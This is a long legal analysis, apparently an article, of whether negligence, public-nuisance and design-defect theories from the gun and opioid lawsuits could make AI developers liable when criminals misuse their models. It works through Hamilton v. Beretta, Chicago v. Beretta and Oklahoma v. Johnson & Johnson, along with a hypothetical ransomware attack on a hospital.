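# Could the Lawsuits Against Gun and Opioid Companies Reach AI Developers? Negligent Marketing, Public Nuisance, Design Defect and Statutory Immunity

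## How these lawsuits work, and where an AI developer stands in the chain of harm

In American law a tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person may sue for money. The usual tort suit concerns something the defendant did directly, such as running a red light or selling a bottle that exploded. Since the late 1990s cities, states and victims have also sued companies over harm that other people did with the companies' products. They sued gun makers over shootings, until Congress shielded the gun industry from most such suits in 2005. They also sued the companies that made, shipped and dispensed opioid painkillers, and many of those companies settled for large sums. Now they are suing the developers of general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Whether a developer must pay when a user uses its model to commit a crime is an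 open question, and the gun and opioid cases are the closest precedents American courts have.

### Mass torts, class actions and test trials

A mass tort is a large set of civil suits over similar harm from the same products or conduct. Courts often manage the suits together, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, with its own facts and damages. In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, and the judgment binds every member who did not opt out. To win money in a class action, plaintiffs must show that their shared questions outweigh their individual ones, and plaintiffs with injury claims seldom can. Song (2025), in *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)*, traces the difficulty to causation, because people exposed to the same product had different lives before and after, so each must prove separately that the product caused the injury.

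OpenAI faced both kinds of suit in a single week of October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers for a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the company's collection of children's data. The next day, lawyers for four individuals filed four separate suits over harm they attribute to OpenAI's products. A company collects data from many children in much the same way, but the circumstances of each breakdown or suicide are different.

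Consolidation spares courts from going through the same evidence in every suit. In the federal system, a committee of judges called the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation can send suits from all over the country to a single judge, who handles everything before trial, including document exchange, witness questioning and motions to dismiss. The suits need only one question of fact in common, and the panel doesn't need the parties' consent. In December 2017, in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, the panel sent 64 opioid suits from nine federal districts to Judge Dan Polster in Ohio. Some plaintiffs and companies had objected that their cases were too different. The panel already knew of 115 more suits that might join. The total has since passed 3,000, according to the lawyer Hayden Miller in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides*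 (2026).

Few of the suits return to their home courts for trial once the preliminary work is done, though they are supposed to. Song cites a 2023 federal report in which only 2.2% of resolved claims had gone back. Judges and lawyers usually end the litigation with a collective settlement before the suits are sent back.

The results of a few test trials, called bellwethers, often determine how much the remaining claims settle for. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate how a jury will view the evidence and what a claim is worth. Those estimates can be unreliable. Some 3,000 people sued General Motors over defective ignition switches, and the judge ordered six test trials. The first collapsed over the plaintiff's perjury, and the second plaintiff could not prove causation. The lead lawyer then settled most of the remaining claims based on those two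 results. Song proposes that courts draw the test cases at random. Lawyers also fight over how alike the cases are. In Los Angeles, where thousands of plaintiffs blame social media platforms for harm to children's mental health, a lawyer for two of them asked the judge to merge their trials. A Meta attorney answered that these were "fundamentally different cases," as Law360 reported in *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

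The ChatGPT suits have got as far as consolidation. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered joint management of twelve suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers who requested this had called chatbot harm "a newly emerging mass tort" with few appellate rulings to go by. OpenAI supported the request, and the plaintiffs in two of the suits opposed it. Consolidation spares a defendant from arguing the same motion in four counties, but a plaintiff with a strong case loses some control over it. By December 1 the number of coordinated suits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

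### Why states and cities sue

On October 14, 2026, the day those four individuals sued, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own state courts, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded safety claims. Florida had sued in June.

A government can sue for its own losses, such as what a county spent on ambulances, addiction treatment and jails. A state can also sue to protect its residents' general health and welfare, a power called *parens patriae*, or "parent of the nation." Cities and counties are not sovereign, so they cannot rely on that power alone. Aliferov (2018) argues in *The Role of Direct-Injury Government-Entity Lawsuits in the Opioid Litigation* that suing for its own losses gives a government an advantage over an addicted patient who sues. A drug company can argue that the patient misused the pills, obtained them illegally or was careless. That defense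 works much less well against a county, which did none of those things. A county can also seek the costs of thousands of addictions in one suit, without needing a court to certify a class.

Nuisance suits also give states bargaining power, and Purcell (2019) argues in *Settling High* that their chief value is in getting companies to negotiate settlements. The precedent is the tobacco litigation, in which 46 states settled with six manufacturers for more than $210 billion. Cities tried a similar strategy from the late 1990s, suing handgun makers to recover what gun violence had cost them. *A Prescription for Disaster*, a law-review article that opposes such suits, describes the results as mixed and objects that the suits give judges and litigants a policy-making role that does not belong to them.

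### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of these suits rest at least partly on negligence, a claim that requires the plaintiff to prove four elements. The first is duty, meaning that the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the plaintiff. The second is breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. The third is causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to recognize. The fourth is damage of a kind that courts compensate.

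Negligent marketing applies those elements to how a company sells its products. The plaintiff claims that the company sold or promoted a product without reasonable care to keep it from people likely to do harm. The product itself need not be defective. In the opioid litigation, cities and counties alleged that manufacturers overstated the drugs' benefits and played down the risks, and that distributors failed to detect and refuse suspicious orders. A similar claim against an AI developer would concern how it decides who gets an account, how it advertises the model, and what its staff do when an account looks suspicious.

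A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as health or safety. Traditional examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. Governments bring most of these claims, because a private person can usually sue only over an injury different in kind from everybody else's. The remedy is abatement, in which the court orders the defendant to stop the interference or pay to clean it up. Miller notes that opioid plaintiffs often chose nuisance to avoid the problems of proof in product liability. A county that pleads nuisance can point to addiction across the county and need not show which company's pill harmed which resident. The main dispute about the theory is whether courts should allow this for a product that is legal to sell.

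Design defect claims concern the product itself. The flaw is in the blueprint, so every copy has it, whereas a bottle with a hairline crack departs from its blueprint. Courts use two tests, whose history Sharkey (2024) sets out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The standard form of this test comes from a 1965 treatise, the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The treatise's 1998 edition also required the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design, one that keeps the benefits while reducing the risk. Few courts adopted that requirement, but most now use some version of risk-utility.

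Neither test was designed for AI misuse. Under the consumer-expectations test, a criminal who asks a model for working malicious code and gets it has received what he expected, and his victim was never a consumer of the model. Under the risk-utility test, the parties would argue over whether the developer could have built a model that refuses him without also refusing security engineers who make similar requests for good reasons. Before applying either test, a court would have to decide whether the model is a product, because courts have traditionally excluded services and many intangible things from product liability. Sharkey wants courts to treat AI as a product because of the scale on which it can do harm.

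### The criminal between the company and the victim

The lawyers who asked for coordination of the ChatGPT suits described their clients' cases as involving consumers injured or killed through using the product. In misuse cases, someone uses the product to harm a third person, usually by committing a crime. These cases are harder for the plaintiff. Most people would blame the criminal first, and the company can cite the crime to argue that it owed the victim no duty, that its own conduct was not the proximate cause of the harm, or that the crime was a superseding cause. These arguments decide most misuse suits before a jury hears whether the company was careful.

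A plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. American courts generally do not require one person to control another to protect a third, unless the defendant has a special relationship with one of them, as a jailer has with a prisoner. The judge decides whether a duty exists, so a defendant can win on this point before handing over any internal documents. OpenAI has made this argument about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

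Proximate cause requires that the harm be connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct for the law to hold the defendant responsible. This depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable and how many independent decisions came between the conduct and the harm. A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that breaks the connection. But if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, courts generally do not treat the crime as superseding. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after two burglaries can still be liable for a third.

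The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what the company knew, and about whom. Every maker of knives or cars knows that some buyers will hurt people, and courts are wary of basing a duty on such general knowledge. Warning signs about a particular buyer are much stronger evidence. The opioid companies were also unusual because the federal Controlled Substances Act already required them to keep their drugs out of illegal channels. Congress has put no comparable duty on AI developers, and Miller's forecast of opioid-style litigation against them does not address this large difference.

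Sharkey suggests that *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* could help plaintiffs. In that 2019 case, the Supreme Court held that equipment makers could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, the maker of an image generator may have to warn or build safeguards once it learns that customers are retraining the model on child abuse material. The analogy is limited because the Court was applying maritime law, and the equipment needed the added part to work as intended, whereas an AI model works without criminal misuse.

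### What the developer can see and stop

An AI developer seldom deals with the victim and often does not deal with the user either. In a common arrangement, the developer trains the model, a business customer builds a product on it, and a user of that product harms the victim. How much the developer can know or prevent depends on how the model reaches the user.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
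|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The account and its conversations | It can refuse a request or close the account |
| An interface sold to businesses | The text that passes through, unless the contract limits storage or review; the business customer's identity, but often not the user's | It can refuse a request, or cut off the business customer and all of that customer's honest users |
| A download | Almost nothing once the copy has left | Almost nothing; it can withhold the next version |

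In the first two rows the developer hosts the model, meaning it runs on computers the developer owns or rents. The third row covers a downloadable model. The developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and anyone can copy and run them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. He concedes that monitoring is often infeasible once the weights are public, and that malicious users can then remove a model's other safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Even so, he thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risk.

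Monitoring users can make a developer easier to sue, which is a little perverse. It gives the developer knowledge about particular accounts that a developer publishing its weights doesn't get, and a plaintiff needs that knowledge most to establish duty and foreseeability.

### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group opens accounts with an AI developer and uses the developer's hosted model to write deceptive emails and malicious code. The group uses these to shut down a hospital's network, which costs the hospital $40 million. Five weeks earlier, the developer's monitoring had flagged two of the group's accounts, but nobody at the company acted.

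The unanswered flag is the hospital's best evidence of breach, and the developer would contest the other elements. It would deny owing the hospital a duty, because the two had never dealt with each other. It would argue that closing the two accounts would have prevented nothing, because the group could have opened new ones or gone to a competitor. It would call the attack a superseding crime. It could also challenge the $40 million, because courts in many states refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, and the parties would dispute whether a disabled network counts as damaged property. A patient physically harmed during the shutdown would not face that last objection, but is one step further from the developer in the chain of harm.

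If the group instead ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own machines, the emails, the code and the loss would be the same, but the developer would have no accounts to flag or close. The hospital's lawyers would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, and the developer would reply that it knew no more about this group than about anyone else who downloaded the model.

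## Hamilton v. Beretta: negligent marketing and the duty to strangers

The two sides in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's leading decision on negligent marketing, had never dealt with each other, like the hospital and the developer in that example. Relatives of six people killed in shootings in and around New York City, along with a teenage survivor and his mother, sued the gun industry over how it sold handguns. In February 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn decided partly in their favor. In April 2001 the state's highest court ruled that the gun makers had owed them no duty of care, so the verdict did not stand.

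### The Brooklyn verdict

The suit began in January 1995 against 49 manufacturers, as Judge Richard Wesley recounts in the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2001). The plaintiffs alleged fraud, design defect and negligent marketing. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, dismissed the fraud and design claims, because New York law did not treat the mere sale of a working handgun as a wrong. He let the marketing claim go to trial. He explained in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (1999) that a company may lawfully sell handguns and still be careless in how it sells them.

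Twenty-five gun makers remained at trial. The plaintiffs argued that these companies sold to distributors without asking where the guns went next. They said the distributors supplied careless or crooked dealers in states with weak gun laws, and traffickers bought guns from those dealers and resold them in New York. Howard Andrews, a biostatistician at Columbia University, told the jury that 85 to 90% of New York's crime guns came from out of state, about 43% of them from the southeast.

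The shooting of Stephen Fox seemed to fit that account. In November 1994, when Fox was sixteen, his friend Alfred Adkins shot him in Queens, leaving him with a bullet in his brain and a severe permanent disability. Fox testified that some weeks earlier he had watched Adkins buy a small black handgun out of the trunk of a car, and there was evidence that the seller said it came from "the south." Police found a .25 caliber cartridge case but never the gun. They recovered the weapon in only one of the seven shootings.

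Some of the strongest testimony came from Robert Hass, a former Smith & Wesson executive. When federal agents trace a crime gun, they ask its manufacturer where it went. Hass said makers could analyze these requests to find the sellers who came up repeatedly, and write contracts that let them drop those sellers, "in the same way a retailer would be cut off who broke price." Since 1985, Sturm Ruger had allowed its distributors to sell only to dealers who kept guns in stock, and the jury cleared it. During deliberations the jurors asked for every distributor agreement in evidence, and they cleared the makers whose contracts barred sales to license holders who had no walk-in shop.

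Baniewicz (2001), in *Is Hamilton v. Accu-Tek a Good Predictor of What the Future Holds*, quotes the note the jurors sent Weinstein after four days: "Please, please give us more direction!!" He told them to carry on, and they reached a verdict two days later. The jury found that 15 of the 25 makers had been negligent and that the negligence of nine had helped cause at least one of the shootings. Only three had to pay damages, all to Fox and his mother. Four families lost on causation. Two others won on causation but received no damages, perhaps, Weinstein thought, because the jury believed the victims had died or lost consciousness at once.

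Fox could not say who had made the gun that injured him, which would ordinarily have ended his case. Weinstein applied market-share liability, under which each company pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales. Courts created the rule for lawsuits over DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer years later and could not tell which of many companies had made their mothers' pills. California's supreme court adopted the rule in 1980, and New York's highest court adopted a version in 1989.

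Weinstein adapted it to guns. If the evidence identified the maker, he told the jury, that company should pay everything. If it narrowed the field to, say, the makers of .25 caliber guns, each should pay according to its share of that class. Otherwise each should pay according to its share of all handguns. The jury put Stephen Fox's damages at $3,950,000 and his mother's at $50,000, which gives these sums:

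| Company | Market share | Owed to Stephen Fox | Owed to Gail Fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | $9,085 | $115 | $9,200 |
| Beretta U.S.A. | 6.03% | $238,185 | $3,015 | $241,200 |
| Taurus | 6.8% | $268,600 | $3,400 | $272,000 |
| All three | 13.06% | $515,870 | $6,530 | $522,400 |

The Foxes' $4 million verdict was therefore worth $522,400. The other 86.94%, nearly $3.5 million, fell on nobody, because each company owed only its own share. (The federal appeals court later gave Taurus's share as 6.08%, which would cut its bill to $243,200. Weinstein's opinion has 6.8% throughout, so the lower figure looks like a slip.)

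The percentages were less precise than they look. The jury kept Taurus's share and American Arms's share the same across a 9 millimeter killing, a .380 killing and the .25 caliber shooting of Fox. The evidence covered each company's share of the overall national handgun market from 1989 to 1994, and Weinstein allowed the jury to infer that a company's share of each caliber was about the same as its overall share. The defense's ballistics expert had named five companies that might have made the gun used to shoot Fox, and Taurus, which owed the most, was not among them.

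### Why New York's highest court found no duty

American Arms, Beretta and Taurus appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The court found no New York precedent that settled the matter, so in August 2000 it asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty of reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns, and whether a court could divide the damages by market share. The state judges unanimously answered no to both questions. The Second Circuit then applied those answers and explained the reasons for them in its own *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001).

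Weinstein had found a duty because the makers knew that criminals were getting their guns, could tighten their sales practices at bearable cost, and profited from the sales, while a bystander could do almost nothing to protect himself. He called the makers the "cheapest cost avoider," a term from the economics of accident law for the party whose liability would bring the most safety and efficiency. He limited the duty to reasonable steps that a maker could take when it sold to its distributors.

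The state judges began with a rule that undercut much of this. They held that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. A court must first find the duty on other grounds, and only then does foreseeability help to settle how far it extends. Without such a rule, anyone who could predict a crime might be liable for it.

The other grounds would have to come from the relationship between the parties, such as the defendant's actual control over the wrongdoer. Beretta had contracts with distributors, and through them some influence over dealers, but it had no dealings with Adkins. On the plaintiffs' account, the gun that injured Fox went from its maker to a distributor, a dealer, a trafficker who took it to New York, the man with the car, and then Adkins. The judges called the connection "remote" and did not accept that the makers were in the best position to prevent the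 harm.

The judges also worried about how many people could sue. A general duty to market handguns carefully would give potentially any victim of an illegal gun a claim against any company that sold handguns. The plaintiffs might have eased that concern by showing that a particular change in sales practices would keep guns from criminals. Their proposals included having makers sell only through dealers with proper shops and end sales at gun shows. A police lieutenant had testified that dealers who kept guns in stock tended not to be involved in trafficking, but the court found no evidence of "any statistically significant relationship between particular classes of dealers and crime guns." Without that evidence, a company's liability might have little to do with whether it had put guns into criminal hands.

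The judges held that guns were too unlike DES for market-share liability. The drug companies had acted in parallel to sell an identical product, the injuries appeared long after the women took it, and the legislature had deliberately revived expired claims. Guns are not identical, and their makers did not all market them in the same way. Difficulty in proving causation was not enough by itself to justify the rule. Weinstein had cited the jury's ability to tell careful makers from careless ones as proof that the duty had limits, but that same ability weakened the plaintiffs' argument for market-share liability. The more the makers differed in how they sold guns, the less a company's total sales could show about how many of its guns reached criminals.

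The plaintiffs asked for a second trial and more time to gather evidence. In August 2001 the Second Circuit refused, because they had already tried the case on the theory they chose. It ordered the case dismissed. Since the gun makers owed no duty, the court did not need to decide whether they had been careless or whether Adkins's crime broke the chain of causation, and the Foxes received nothing from them.

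### What a stronger case would need

The state judges limited their answer to "the evidence presented here," which left room for a plaintiff with better evidence. Wesley noted in a footnote that, in federal data for 1998, about 1.2% of licensed dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers. The data did not show whether a dealer's count was high because its owner was dishonest or because it sold many guns, and the court thought it neither feasible nor appropriate to make manufacturers investigate. The case would have been different if the plaintiffs had proved that particular dealers were known sources of crime guns and that a maker could have kept the gun in question out of their hands.

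The court also left open a claim for negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the owner knows, or has reason to know, is unfit to have it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The lender is at fault for what he knew about the friend when he handed over the keys, even if the car has no defect and he has no control over how the friend drives. The Hamilton plaintiffs argued that the makers had entrusted guns to irresponsible distributors and dealers. The court accepted that such a duty might sometimes arise, but it found no evidence that the makers had reason to know their distributors were regularly making "substantial sales of guns into the gun-trafficking market," as the Second Circuit quotes it.

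Twelve years later, in *Williams v Beemiller, Inc* (2013), a state appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, considered much stronger allegations. Daniel Williams sued companies that had supplied the handgun used to shoot him. He alleged that they knowingly took part in selling 140 handguns, 87 of them in one transaction, to a trafficking ring that used a straw purchaser, a stand-in who buys guns for people who cannot legally do so. The court let the negligence claim proceed. It explained that in *Hamilton* nobody could connect a particular maker with a particular criminal, whereas these defendants, if the allegations were true, were "a direct link in the causal chain" and could realistically have prevented the harm. It left a jury to decide whether the shooting was a foreseeable result of supplying traffickers in bulk.

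The court ruled only on what Williams had alleged, which he still had to prove. The ruling is nonetheless useful to later plaintiffs because the court seems to have treated the sellers' knowledge and their power to refuse to sell to the ring as enough for a duty, even though they had no control over the ring in any ordinary sense.

### Is an AI developer the gun maker or the dealer?

If the hospital argued only that criminals are known to use AI models to write malicious code, it would lose under *Hamilton*, because the gun makers had the same kind of general knowledge. The two flagged accounts bring its case closer to Williams's.

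A developer that hosts its own model and sells accounts directly is both maker and dealer, with no distributor between it and the criminal group. In one respect it is closer to the crime than a gun dealer, who loses sight of the gun after the sale. The developer supplies its product again with every request, so it went on supplying the group for five weeks after the flag. If it kept its logs, they may also tie the code that hit the hospital to particular accounts on particular days, a link Fox lacked. The hospital would then not need market-share liability. If nobody could tell which company's model had produced the code, market-share liability would be unlikely to help the hospital, because models differ in their abilities and safeguards much as guns and gun marketing do.

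The hospital would argue that the developer owed it a duty because the developer had a specific warning about the accounts and could close them. A court could limit the duty to accounts that the company's monitoring had flagged. Almost any organization with a computer network might still be a victim, but only those harmed through a flagged account could sue, which answers much of the concern about unlimited claims. Plaintiffs are already trying a version of this theory in a negligent-entrustment count against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

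A developer that sells other businesses access to its model is closer to Beretta's position, because its customer deals with the user, as a gun dealer does. Under *Hamilton*, the hospital would have to show that the developer had reason to know this particular customer was regularly serving criminals. That may be easier to show than it was for guns, because a developer that is allowed to review the traffic can often read the requests themselves, whereas no one could tell from a trace count why a dealer's number was high.

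*Hamilton* favors the developer almost completely when the model is downloaded, because there are no accounts to flag. The hospital's remaining argument, that releasing the weights was itself careless, resembles one that a New York court rejected before *Hamilton*. As Weinstein describes it, survivors of a shooting on the Long Island Railroad and relatives of the victims sued Sturm Ruger for selling the gunman's type of pistol to civilians at all. The court held in 1996 that a manufacturer has no duty to refrain from lawfully distributing a product that isn't defective. The hospital would need to show a defect, or find evidence that the developer knew something about this group in particular, for instance because the developer's staff had helped the group set up the model.

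For the hosted model, the developer's best reply is that a flag is only a suspicion. There are few innocent reasons to buy 87 handguns at once, but a criminal and a security tester may ask for much the same code. If the monitoring system flags 10,000 accounts a month and 200 of them belong to criminals, 98% of the flags are false alarms. The developer can argue that a flag does not show what caused it, as the gun makers could about a dealer with many traces. To check every flag, staff would have to read the conversations of 9,800 innocent customers. The developer also has no reporting duty like the one opioid distributors had for suspicious orders. It would add that being able to close two accounts does not give it control over a criminal group.

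An AI developer could also borrow an objection that the law professor Anthony Sebok made to the Brooklyn verdict in FindLaw's *Smoking Guns*. He argued that monitoring dealers is expensive, as is cutting some of them off regardless of fault, so the verdict might raise the price of guns for everyone without changing how criminals get them. That would amount to a gun tax. Sebok would have been glad to see Congress pass one, but he did not think a negligence suit should impose it. The developer would make the same point about higher prices and more refusals for honest users.

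These replies work better against a duty to search for dangerous users than against a duty to look at a warning the company already has. The New York judges would not require gun makers to look for corrupt dealers, but they did not excuse a maker that knew of one and kept supplying it. The outcome would probably depend on what the flag contained and who saw it. If it was one of thousands of low-confidence alerts, the developer has a good chance of dismissal under *Hamilton*. If it recorded a user asking how to lock a named hospital out of its files, the developer would find it much harder to distinguish itself from the sellers in *Williams*.

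## Chicago v. Beretta and Oklahoma v. Johnson and Johnson: public nuisance and its limits

The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* lost because gun makers owed no duty to strangers. A government that sues for public nuisance hopes to avoid that problem by suing over harm to the whole public. Chicago tried this against the gun industry, and Oklahoma tried it against the drug company Johnson & Johnson. Both won in a lower court but lost in their state's highest court, for overlapping reasons.

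### Chicago's suit against gun makers and dealers

Chicago banned handguns, but people could buy them in suburban shops and bring them home. In November 1998 the city and Cook County sued 18 manufacturers, 4 distributors and 11 dealers. The city and county alleged that the manufacturers and distributors oversupplied guns to places with looser gun laws, knowing that people would carry many of them into the city.

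The plaintiffs' most specific evidence concerned the dealers. Undercover police officers had posed as customers, and the complaint described dealers who completed sales even when the buyer's words or behavior pointed to illegal use. Against the manufacturers, the city relied mainly on federal gun traces. Twenty of them, fewer than 3% of the manufacturers in the database, had made about 48% of the nearly 859,000 guns traced nationwide over a decade. The complaint did not give the companies' shares of gun sales, so these figures, like the trace counts in *Hamilton*, could have reflected high sales. The figures for distributors were stronger evidence. Half of the traced guns that the defendant distributors had handled turned up in a crime within 834 days of their first sale, against 1,386 days for other distributors. A short interval suggests that somebody bought the gun to resell it, and it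 does not depend on how many guns the company sells.

The city and county sought more than $433 million for the costs of gun violence from 1994 to 1998, including ambulances, hospital care, police work, and the prosecution and defense of people accused of gun crimes. They also sought punitive damages and court orders changing how the dealers did business. One order would have barred dealers from selling a customer a second gun within 30 days. Another would have required Chicago buyers to prove that they had somewhere outside the city to keep the gun.

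The trial judge dismissed Chicago's suit in 2000, but an appeals court revived it. In November 2004, the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed it for good in *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* According to JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004), the vote was unanimous, and the court threw out a similar suit by victims of gun violence the same day.

The judges doubted that a public right was at stake. The public shares a right to clean air, but each person has a separate right not to be shot, and the city seemed to be treating thousands of these individual rights as one public right. The judges also worried that if the public had a right to be free from the risk that people will misuse lawful products, a city could sue brewers over drunk drivers, or phone makers over drivers who text. They did not finally decide whether a public right was at stake, because they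 found the claim failed for other reasons.

One reason was that the city still had to show a duty, even though it had sued for public nuisance. The court held that a lawful business can create a public nuisance if it operates unreasonably. But if the state already regulates the business heavily, a plaintiff must show that the company broke the rules or was otherwise negligent, or that the rules themselves are invalid. The city had not alleged a specific violation by any of these companies, so it had to rely on negligence, which requires a duty. The judges found that manufacturers and distributors owed the public no duty to keep their guns away from criminals. They reasoned that changing how the companies sold guns would be an immense burden, and that the benefit was speculative because criminals could buy other companies' guns from other dealers.

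The dealers argued that a company cannot be liable for a nuisance involving an object it no longer controls. The judges disagreed, holding that for a movable object like a gun, lack of control at the time of the injury "is not an absolute bar to liability." Earlier cases that required control mostly concerned land, where a court cannot sensibly order someone to clean up property he has no right to enter. The judges treated lack of control as one factor in deciding causation and what a court could usefully order. The orders the city wanted would govern future sales, so the dealers could obey them without controlling any gun they had already sold.

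The dealers won on proximate cause instead. The judges held that a shopkeeper could not reasonably foresee that his lawful sales, together with those of unrelated shops and the later crimes of many strangers, would create a nuisance in another city. This is the least convincing part of the opinion if foreseeability means what a person could predict. The dealers knew about Chicago's gun laws and knew that some of their customers lived there. The judges' policy reasons were more convincing, such as that other dealers would make the sales if these ones stopped.

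They also ruled out the $433 million. Illinois is one of the states that refuse tort damages for purely financial loss, and the city had not claimed any damage to its own property. The court also adopted a rule that a government cannot bill a wrongdoer for ordinary public services unless a statute allows it. The rule comes from a 1983 case in which Flagstaff, Arizona, tried to charge a railway for the emergency response to a derailment. The rule has an exception for the cost of abating a nuisance, but Chicago had conceded that it could not feasibly collect the illegal guns, so the money would have paid for the consequences of the nuisance without removing it.

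### Why Cincinnati's suit survived

Two years earlier the Ohio Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* It voted four to three to reverse the dismissal of a similar suit and send the case back for trial, according to the Federalist Society's *The Rise and Fall of Lead Paint Litigation in Ohio*. The majority held that the way a company designs, markets or sells a product can be a public nuisance if it unreasonably interferes with a public right.

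The Ohio judges disagreed about control. They accepted that gun makers do not control a gun when somebody fires it, but the nuisance the city alleged was the illegal market, and it claimed the gun makers controlled that market's creation and supply. The judges also thought the city might recover the cost of its services, because the gun makers' alleged misconduct was continuous, unlike a single derailment. The Illinois judges thought continuous misconduct gave a city less reason to ask a court for the money, because a city can plan and budget for a predictable expense more easily than for a disaster.

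Part of the difference between the two rulings is procedural. The Ohio ruling only gave Cincinnati the chance to prove its case. To get that far, an Ohio plaintiff needed just a short statement of its claim, whereas an Illinois plaintiff had to allege specific facts about each defendant.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which argues for limits on such suits, describes the Ohio court as one of the only courts in the country to accept this view of nuisance. That slightly overstates it, since Indiana's highest court allowed the city of Gary's nuisance suit against gun makers in 2003, and a New Jersey appeals court allowed another. Ohio's legislature later amended the state's product liability statute, in 2005 and 2007, to limit such claims, according to Court News Ohio, and the Ohio Supreme Court (2024) held that the statute barred two counties' nuisance suit against opioid pharmacies.

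### How an Oklahoma judge arrived at $465 million

Unlike Chicago, Oklahoma had evidence that a defendant had misled people. It sued three groups of opioid makers in June 2017. Purdue Pharma settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. The state then dropped every claim against Johnson & Johnson except public nuisance, and Judge Thad Balkman heard that claim without a jury over 33 days in 2019.

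Johnson & Johnson sold a fentanyl patch and several painkiller tablets. Balkman found that its marketing overstated the benefits of opioids and played down the dangers. For example, the company told doctors that a patient who kept asking for higher doses might have "pseudoaddiction," meaning that he was in pain and needed more of the drug. Some Oklahoma doctors testified that they had relied on misleading information from the company and would not prescribe the same way now. Both sides agreed that opioid sales in the state quadrupled between 1994 and 2006.

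Balkman ruled for the state on August 26, 2019, calling the crisis a "temporary public nuisance that can be abated," as NonDoc's *Read the full Johnson & Johnson opioid ruling by Judge Thad Balkman* reported. He based the award on the cost of repairing the damage, not on the company's sales or earnings. Using the state's abatement plan, he added up the cost of 21 government programs for one year, which came to $572,102,028. The largest item was $232,947,710 for treating addiction, and another $103,277,835 was for pain management, according to newspaper coverage collected in KFF Health News' *Judge Rules Johnson & Johnson Must Pay $572M In Opioid Lawsuit*. The state had asked for about $17 billion, but Balkman left it to legislators to decide whether the programs needed more than one year of funding.

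The judge's award against Johnson & Johnson included $107,683,000 for the care of babies born dependent on opioids, but the correct figure was $107,683, as JURIST's *Oklahoma judge reduces J&J opioid settlement by $100 million* (2019) explained. "That will be the last time I use that calculator," he told the lawyers, according to Courthouse News (2019). Correcting that error alone would have reduced the award to $464,526,711. The final judgment in November 2019 was for $465,026,711, according to News 9 (2019), so he must have made another change that added $500,000.

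Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids in Oklahoma. (Its subsidiaries had also supplied ingredients to other opioid makers, but the state conceded that it could not base liability on those sales.) Balkman did not reduce the award to match that share, and he gave no credit for the $355 million that the other companies had paid. Had he done either, the bill would have been very different:

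| Way of calculating the award | Johnson & Johnson's bill |
|---|---|
| 20 years of the plan, as the state asked on appeal | About $9.3 billion |
| One year of the plan, as Balkman ordered | $465,026,711 |
| One year, minus the other companies' settlements | $110,026,711 |
| One year, scaled to 3% of prescriptions | About $14 million |

Weinstein's jury in Brooklyn had made each gun maker pay only in proportion to its share of sales. An abatement award can be much larger because it is based on the cost of addressing the whole problem. Balkman reasoned that the company had helped cause a single crisis and that the state could not treat only 3% of it.

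### Why the state's highest court took the award away

In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment and entered no award in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), with five justices in the majority, one dissenting and three not taking part. It was the first appellate decision on whether states could use public nuisance against opioid makers, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, and most trial courts had been letting such claims go ahead.

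Oklahoma's nuisance statute covers anyone who endangers the health or safety of others by unlawfully doing an act or failing to perform a duty. That wording could easily cover deceptive drug marketing, but the majority found that in a century of cases Oklahoma courts had applied the statute only to crimes and to harm involving property, such as sewage, quarry dust or forty cats in one house. It refused to extend the statute to the sale of a lawful product for three reasons.

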